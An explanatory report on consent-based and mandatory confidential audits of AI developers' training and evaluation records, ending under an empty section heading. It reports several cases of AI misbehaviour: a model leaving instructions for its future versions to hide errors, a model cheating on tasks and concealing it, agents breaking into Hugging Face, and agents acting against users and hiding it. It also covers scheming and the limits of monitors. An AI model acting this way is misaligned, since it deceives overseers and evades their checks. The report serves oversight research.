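# Consent-based and mandatory confidential audits of AI developers' records

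## What is a confidential audit of an AI developer, and who must consent to what?

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six researchers from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months and read records of how it trained its models. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive the people running them. Under the two organisations' terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove the evidence behind them.

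In a confidential audit, outsiders examine records that the public cannot see, and they may disclose only part of what they find. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. The practice is new for AI developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that it rests mostly on private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. People want these audits because they can learn so little about a developer from outside. A user can test a finished model at length without discovering what it was trained on, and developers often don't disclose this. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford's research centre CRFM, lists the company's five largest public sources of training data as "Not disclosed".

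Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They define an evaluation more broadly, as any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Giving a model a hundred hacking tasks and counting its successes is an evaluation. An auditor might run the same test, but would also check whether the developer ran it before release, as it had promised in its policy, and whether the published score matches the logs. The audited party is the firm or state whose records and conduct the auditor examines, which in AI means the developer rather than the model.

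Some work described as outside assessment fits this definition poorly. Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models, also signed with OpenAI in November, but its work will be read mainly by OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi likens it to contracting. Brundage and colleagues considered the best practice in AI in January 2026 to be engagements that last a few weeks and rely heavily on the company's own statements. They concede that some other fields would not count these as audits.

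### The records at issue

Training records are easiest to understand in the order a developer creates them. The developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection, the training data. The model then attempts tasks in environments, which are software settings such as a code repository with a bug in it, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training process adjusts the model to increase these scores, called reward signals, in a method known as reinforcement learning. The record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning and each action it took, is called a rollout. The developer also periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which an auditor can use to test how the model behaved partway through training. Engineers also intervene during training by dropping a faulty environment, changing a reward or going back to an earlier checkpoint.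 Their notes on these interventions can show what they noticed and when.

These records can reveal problems that a test of the finished product might miss. During training, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to OpenAI findings reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Training data can also clarify what a good test score means. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an argument by John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, that when a model is tested for resistance to shutdown, only someone with the training data and test logs can tell whether the developer had trained it to do well on that test.

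Evaluation records include the test designs (the questions, prompts and scoring rules), the results and the full transcripts. The transcripts matter because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, according to earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI reported by UA.News. Monitoring logs record what automated checks flagged while models worked inside the company. Incident files cover occasions when something went wrong, and decision memos explain why managers thought the results were good enough to go ahead.

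ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reproduces OpenAI's list of what it opens to assessors: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. Brundage and colleagues' longer list adds board minutes, approval emails, logs of computing use and casual conversations with employees.

### Five permissions

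Consent to an audit consists of five separate permissions, and a developer can keep control of some after losing control of others.

The developer may first have to agree to an audit. Access is consent-based if the developer can refuse, narrow or end it, and mandatory if the law requires the developer to open its records and refusal has legal consequences. Access can be consent-based even when the auditor is a government body. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have tested its systems. OpenAI tied its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro. The accord carries no legal penalty, so this is still consent, though political pressure makes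 it somewhat less free.

The next step is choosing the auditor. OpenAI picked its four assessors itself. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose has caused recurring problems in other industries. These problems arise because even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may want to be hired again.

An audit's scope requires separate permission, and whoever sets it also decides what the auditor will not look for. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether a malicious user could retrain the model gpt-oss-120b to exceed the company's own danger thresholds. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope, and METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow. A narrow scope can still allow a thorough review, and METR produced 17 recommendations.

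Even within an agreed scope, the developer may still control access to each record and interview. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo's researchers may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which is a concession, but OpenAI still decides whether to allow it.

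The terms for publication, the last stage, vary widely. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval before posting it. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, Apollo obtained better terms, which allow it to publish what amounts to a redaction statement, an explanation of how any redactions affect its conclusions. Readers of Apollo's report still won't see the redacted evidence, but they should learn how much its absence weakens the findings.

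OpenAI largely held all five permissions in these cases, so they are easy to mistake for a single permission. They are separate when a company listed on a stock exchange has its accounts audited. The law requires the audit, but the company still picks and pays its auditor, and it can physically withhold a document. Under the auditing standards that Brundage and colleagues cite, the auditor can hold an unjustified refusal against the company.

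Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains. A signatory therefore cannot easily refuse evaluators altogether, but it can still negotiate what they see. Governments often give standing consent by joining an inspection treaty, which means they agree once and must then admit inspectors without approving each visit.

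### Compulsion and confidentiality are separate questions

An auditor may need the developer's consent to enter, or the developer may be required to let the auditor in. In either case, the findings can be restricted or open to the public, which gives four combinations.

| | Most findings stay private | Findings become public |
|---|---|---|
| **The audited party agreed** | The 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring system | An outside review of an OpenAI training mistake |
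| **The law compels it** | A supervisor's examination of a bank | Spot checks and recalls of consumer goods |

The training mistake in the upper right was that OpenAI accidentally graded a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it. OpenAI published an analysis that found no such damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which drew on discussion with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees with that analysis, and its reasoning is public. Apollo has also published key findings from tests that developers agreed to. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with other models and reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, meaning covert action by the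 model against its developer's intentions.

A bank cannot refuse examination by its supervisor, but the report normally stays between the two of them. Checks on consumer goods in the European Union show that compulsory oversight can also be public. Brundage and colleagues note that authorities there spot-check products and can order recalls. A recall has to be publicized to work. These checks concern products more than private records, so they are only loosely comparable to an audit of an AI developer.

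An audit can be confidential whether or not the developer consents to it. People confuse "confidential" with "voluntary" because recent AI audits have mostly been both, with the developer granting access in exchange for the evaluator's promise of discretion. The distinction matters to anyone drafting a law. A statute that forced developers to open every training log to a regulator, but had no publication terms, could leave the public knowing no more than before. The public might learn more from a voluntary agreement with strong publication terms, even if the auditor saw less.

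### Why auditors do not simply publish everything

Trade secrets are the most familiar objection to full publication. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a rival could copy them from a detailed enough report. They could also leak without publication. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and CNA reports that AI companies have a similar fear about assessors working inside their organizations.

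Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality, at least for a time. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and found two new vulnerabilities. Combined with a way to hijack the agent, they allowed an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems available to the agent in that session. Publishing the method before the flaws were fixed would have helped attackers. OpenAI described the flaws in September, so this kind of secrecy can be temporary.

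Personal data has no date after which it becomes safe to release. Training data and user logs can contain information about private individuals, and privacy law limits who, including auditors, may see some datasets. Hazardous findings also stay dangerous for a long time. An account of how a model helped with a step towards a biological weapon could help someone take that step. Brundage and colleagues observe that in biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may be unfit for wide release.

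Auditors also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the private test questions, it can train its next model on them, and the test then measures very little. *Position* (2025), whose full title includes the phrase "ensuring mutual privacy", considers the privacy needs of both evaluators and developers and explores cryptographic and hardware methods for meeting them.

Each of these reasons justifies hiding a record from the public more readily than hiding it from the auditor. Charnock and colleagues argue that nondisclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts can probably contain the risks of deeper access. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end its staff refer to unreleased models only by codename. Such measures let an auditor read a great deal while publishing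 little. A developer could still call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, so it matters who rules on disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to arbitration and have the auditor attest that any public summary is fair.

An auditor and the public can thus learn very different things from the same exercise. For its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, METR prepared private reports on each company as well as a first Frontier Risk Report, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Comparing consent with compulsion therefore requires looking at what each lets both the auditor and the public know.

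## Which records must an auditor see to support which conclusion?

An auditor has to start from the claim being tested and ask what evidence would show it to be false. A developer can give an auditor access to thousands of files and still leave out the few that are relevant to the claim. The table lists the records an auditor would use to test four claims about a developer.

| Claim | Records the auditor needs | What remains unknown without them |
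|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | A version of the model without refusal training or safety filters; its raw reasoning; permission to train it further; the developer's own test methods, transcripts and results; an account of hazardous material in the training data | Whether a low score means that the model could not do the task, declined to do it, or faced a poor test |
| Training did not reward deception | Checkpoints from across the training run; fine-tuning data, environments and reward signals; rollouts with their scores; notes of interventions | Whether deception appeared and earned reward partway through, and whether later training removed it or only hid it |
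| Monitoring would catch misconduct | The monitor's design and alert thresholds; alert logs; a sample of transcripts that raised no alert; incident files; a chance to test the monitor directly | How much misconduct the monitor missed, and which activity it never covered |
| The firm followed its own safety policy | The policy as it stood on each date; dated test results; decision memos, approval emails and board minutes; records of computing use; staff interviews | Whether the tests came before the decision, who knew about bad results, and whether models ran inside the company without review |

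An auditor with fewer records can still show that a developer's claim is false. One transcript in which the model gives real help with a weapon is enough to refute the claim that it never does. Confirming a claim takes many more records, because the auditor must be able to say that a search would have found the problem if it existed.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

A released product refuses many requests, so someone who tests it from outside often can't tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing to. Charnock and colleagues designed three access levels around this kind of test, based on what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

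At Access Level 1, evaluators prompt the model and read its replies and raw reasoning. They also get intermediate checkpoints and a variant without harmlessness training, and they can switch off the safety filters. The developer tells them which topics it excluded from the training data, which hazardous topics it kept, and how well its filters perform. The developer need only make assertions about its internal tests. OpenAI once assured METR, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues think this level supports no more than basic assurance, because evaluators will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities.

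Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, or training the model further on data that the evaluators choose. This can bring out a capability that the model seemed to lack. Evaluators also see the probability that the model gave to each word, so they need fewer replies to estimate how often it would behave in a certain way. The developer also describes its internal test methods in detail. Charnock and colleagues expect Level 2 to give evaluators more reliable results and help them target their attacks on the safeguards. It discloses no more about the training data than Level 1 does.

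At Access Level 3, evaluators can inspect and alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. They also receive a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports with transcripts, and the thresholds at which the filters act. Charnock and colleagues believe this level would probably give the most accurate risk assessments. In January 2026, they reported that no outside evaluator had tried such deep access on a closed commercial model. They also found no leading developer that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than Level 1 requires.

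Auditors also need at least 20 business days for the first two levels, the period that the EU code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and more for the third. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Extra documents are also of little use, because evaluators don't have time to read them.

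### How much more an auditor learns by looking inside the model

Charnock and colleagues based their levels on published practice, earlier research and expert discussion, so their account of how much confidence each level gives is a judgement rather than a measurement. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured part of this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied how far the auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. They used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, to represent the auditor, and its number of parameters (adjustable values) to represent computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points.

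| | Fairness | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit question** | What is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Was the reported answer the one the model gave to this query? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| **Access** | Prediction, then raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, then raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, then word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
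| **Queries** | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| **Probe parameters** | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. In the experiment, the auditor saw the layers nearest the output first, then worked back towards the input.

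In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

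In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking about equally confident. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these raised the average to only about 0.69. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

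For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which a hidden instruction told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with all 3,000 transcripts.

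Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A law that set one depth of access for every model would therefore give auditors quite different levels of confidence in their conclusions about different models.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one setting, a model responds to a harmful request by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 in this setting, roughly chance. Training on more transcripts often made the probes perform slightly worse on new lies, perhaps because they had learned features specific to the original ones. A high score on a known form of deception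 is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would detect an unfamiliar one.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. Their example was a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), which is very hard to find through queries even with the full dataset. Both positions fit the experimental results, because whether auditors can make up for limited access depends on the claim they are checking. More queries could replace access to the model's internals in tests of fairness, but no number of queries exposed a substituted answer when the probe had access only to predictions.

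In their experiment, Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to weights (the values a model learns in training), training data, internal documents or deployment logs, though they suggest that others could extend the method to these. Two of their three tasks used very small classifiers with five inputs. The results do not measure how much an auditor gains from a decision memo or a monitoring log.

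In an auditing game, the organisers know what is wrong with a model and the players have to discover it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues reported a game in 2025 in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries and read replies did not. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the successful team had both. Unlike the players, real auditors also don't know in advance that there is something to find.

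### Finding out what training rewarded

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for examining the training run itself. According to Apollo, a scheming model could pass every test of its final version only if it misbehaved solely when its developers could not catch it, and if its reasoning was too obscure for testers to predict its behaviour in other situations. Otherwise, testers could find robust evidence in the finished model. If both conditions held, the clearest evidence might be in an earlier checkpoint, from before the model became careful or before training hid the revealing behaviour.

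Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training. It also says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild, so even an assessor with perfect access would not know exactly how to test for one. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption. But its argument for reading training records doesn't depend on scheming alone, since checking a claim that training did not reward deception also requires evidence about training.

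Testing intermediate checkpoints is the easiest part of such an assessment to arrange. The developer can run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests and return the rollouts, or it can let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research considers direct access strictly more useful, because the evaluator can follow up on a strange result. Either way, the results only show how the model behaves on the tests that were run.

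To learn whether a model deceived during its real training and earned reward for it, an auditor has to inspect the training data, environments, reward signals and rollouts. The inspection can also show whether the model learned to deceive from a single faulty dataset, which the developer can remove, or from a weak incentive spread across hundreds of environments, which is harder to fix. Apollo worries that staff under pressure to ship a model will favour the explanation with the easier fix.

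An auditor who sees all the data that went into a model could still come away with false confidence. Suppose developers notice alarming reasoning during a training run and respond by training on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. If they do this often enough, the result is hard to distinguish from training the model to conceal what it is thinking. Apollo therefore proposes a process review, in which the developer hands over a log of what it saw at each decision point and what it changed. Researchers don't yet know how much of this correction is acceptable, so a reviewer could describe it accurately and still have no standard for passing or failing it.

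Investigating a known incident calls for similar records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR set out what a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would ask whether an agent deceived people, copies of the model colluded, or the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addressed the cause.

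To investigate an incident in depth, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would need complete transcripts or the environments in which the incident happened, and interviews with staff. They would also run automated classifiers over the training data to count how often similar conduct occurred. An even deeper investigation would include ablations, which remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that all this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. According to Redwood Research, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. However, Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

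Full access to a developer's records does not guarantee that an auditor can explain a model's behavior. Anthropic examined its own training after a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 and could not identify a single root cause for some of the model's biased reasoning. It did find that such reasoning had declined across its production models, and it offered a hypothesis about which training changes had caused the decline. Its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. An outside auditor with the same records might do no better, so if the auditor found no cause, the training process could still be responsible. The records would at least let the auditor check how thoroughly the developer had looked.

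### Checking the monitors and the managers

To judge how reliably a monitor would catch misconduct, an auditor needs its recall, the share of all misconduct that triggers an alert. Recall cannot be calculated from the alert log alone, because the log shows only what the monitor caught. Under the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, evaluators receive performance figures for safety filters at Level 1 but can inspect and test the filters directly only at Level 3. Below Level 3, they depend on how well the developer chose its test cases.

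An auditor can estimate what a monitor misses in two ways. One is to read a random sample of transcripts that raised no alert, which works poorly if misconduct is rare. The other is to plant examples of misconduct and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 100 out of 100 independent examples, the true miss rate for examples of that kind could still be close to 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The result is also weak evidence about tactics the auditor didn't plant.

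Incident files help an auditor judge whether monitoring logs are reliable, because they show what real agents have tried. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. An auditor who reads such a file has good reason to ask whether an agent could have altered the logs.

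Tests of models and monitors can't establish whether managers kept their promises. An evaluator with complete access to a model's internals could still not know whether the board saw the test results before approving a release. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies, and the levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are easy to confuse with the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which have similar labels.

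At AI Assurance Level 1, which matches best practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier developers. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Auditors at Level 3 would make still fewer assumptions. At Level 4, they could rule out material deception by the company.

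Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's access to match the level of assurance sought, so the records required change as that level rises. Computing records can reveal a model in internal use even if no memo mentions it, because running the model takes processing time. Interviews can reveal concerns that staff raised but that were left out of the minutes. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it once those conditions no longer held, since an update to a model can make an accurate finding misleading within days.

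In their judgement, Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor today can compare records with one another and with what staff say, but can't prove that the company supplied every record. The conclusion that a company followed its policy therefore still depends partly on trust, or on how much the company would lose if someone later discovered a missing file.

### Giving auditors access without losing the secrets

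Every outsider with access brings accounts and computers that an intruder can attack. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

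A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, tried to map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper drew on 39 experts and had financial or other support from Google, which develops such models. It notes that Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023 and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

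Hurel and colleagues rate different kinds of access against different threats. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the greatest risk, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rate training data as a high risk for accidental exposure and for "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model. Queries and evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, though a rival could use a large number of queries to train an imitation. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. If the ratings are roughly right, the records that would show whether training rewarded deception are also among the more dangerous to share.

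How to protect a secret depends on its size. Apollo points out that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep the analysis on its own machines and limit how much data leaves them. Other secrets, such as a detail of the training algorithm, are short enough for an evaluator to remember, so a developer relies mostly on nondisclosure agreements to protect them. Apollo expects process reviews to raise fewer problems than data inspections, since the developer can redact a log of decisions before sharing it.

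The taskforce proposes that auditors could work in secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer system) or in environments from which they can't export files. The developer and the auditing organisation would screen staff, check the auditor's own security before granting access, and record each session. Credentials would expire automatically, and contracts would require the auditor to destroy data afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read especially sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement.

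A developer can also start with less valuable records. Apollo proposes sharing the data from a short stretch of training between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or from an older run that competitors would no longer gain much from copying. These records would be useful for developing methods, but inspecting an older run can't support a claim about a newer model.

Some confidentiality protections weaken the audit. Apollo describes an audit in which the evaluator writes instructions for an automated search of the training data, the developer runs it, and the evaluator sees only the scores. The evaluator must then trust that the developer searched all the data and reported the real scores. In Goyal and colleagues' second experiment, probes given only final answers could not detect substitutions at all, which is some reason for caution. Apollo would let evaluators see selected raw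 examples, such as those with the highest scores. This would improve the searches, but the developer's systems would still select the examples. Secure enclaves remove some of this dependence on the developer, but Charnock and colleagues warn that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before they work reliably on very large computations.

These methods resolve much of the security objection if someone builds them. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control they list. A developer that has not prepared a secure environment can therefore truthfully say that it has no safe way to show an auditor its training data. An access agreement or a law can prevent this by setting a deadline for preparing the environment.

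## What have AI developers shown outside reviewers by agreement?

Some developers have opened records to outsiders before any law required it, and METR was the reviewer in several of the best-documented cases. It has tested single models before release, assessed four companies at once, and investigated an incident on OpenAI's premises. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

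### Testing one model under a nondisclosure agreement

In June 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and query both the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores, accounts of times the model had misbehaved, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier work. METR did not get deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, and it writes that a traditional pre-release evaluation therefore can't establish whether further training is only teaching models to evade monitoring.

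OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look for confidential material and not interfere with its conclusions about safety, and it reports that their review changed neither the conclusions nor the tone of the text. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

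OpenAI's right to block publication may have extended to METR's main conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still reached its main conclusion, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish the conclusion.

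OpenAI let METR publish its findings that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. But METR's overall conclusion was favourable, so this was not a hard test of the understanding.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says its outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements so that it can show them non-public information. OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, and says payment never depends on the result.

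The contract extracts that OpenAI published with this explanation give the company broad control. One allows assessors to publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. That extract treats an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with any work the assessor created by using the model. A model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it on the proposed publication date, so a launch loosens the restriction. Read literally, the extract would require an assessor to get permission before publishing an alarming finding about a model that OpenAI never released.

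METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and it sees value in developers sharing technical details in confidence. The problem is that the same approval process can also cover a report's conclusions, and in June only an informal understanding kept approval of conclusions separate from the check for confidential details.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports

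Anthropic has let METR examine the company's written case that its models are safe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They used "sabotage" to mean actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic released METR's review alongside it.

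For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal critique, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower over the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers.

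Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to redact. METR applied four tests:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound
- whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, trains its models and runs internal research, citing the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed with those reasons and found only one group of redactions material to its assessment. These concerned how much the newer models differed from earlier ones, and METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in training computation, along with some details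 of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers still could not see the estimate, but they now knew that METR had used it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same tests to the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that disclosing any of them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It had minor objections that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have released part of another passage with little harm.

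These tests covered only material that Anthropic had put in the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each answer. Some of the answers mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to its predecessor. After learning privately how the training had changed, METR thought the predecessor's behaviour could not provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

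After Anthropic privately shared more results, METR also lowered the severity of its concern about whether Anthropic's training environments rewarded models for seeking power. METR learned that Anthropic's automated scan had failed on 4 percent of the environments, which staff then checked in a basic way by hand, and it published that figure in its review. For other objections, METR noted only that private correspondence had resolved them, so readers could not always tell why it was satisfied.

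Editing before publication hides some disagreements. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3, according to METR. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues in its own report, which improved the report but left readers unable to judge the first draft. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the version of the report it first received and a revised version, and recommended that people read the first review. METR (2026) did the same in May for Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. Publishing both reviews takes little extra work and preserves evidence of what the reviewer changed.

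A reviewer who reads an unredacted report still sees only the evidence the company gathered. Anthropic's main evidence for limits on Opus 4.6's ability to act alone was a small survey of its employees, and METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch worrying new capabilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its confidence rested partly on public information, since people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

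The company's report also limits what its reviewer assesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. Repeated reviews can reduce this problem. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports published by early November 2026, including two on the August report.

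### Assessing four companies at once

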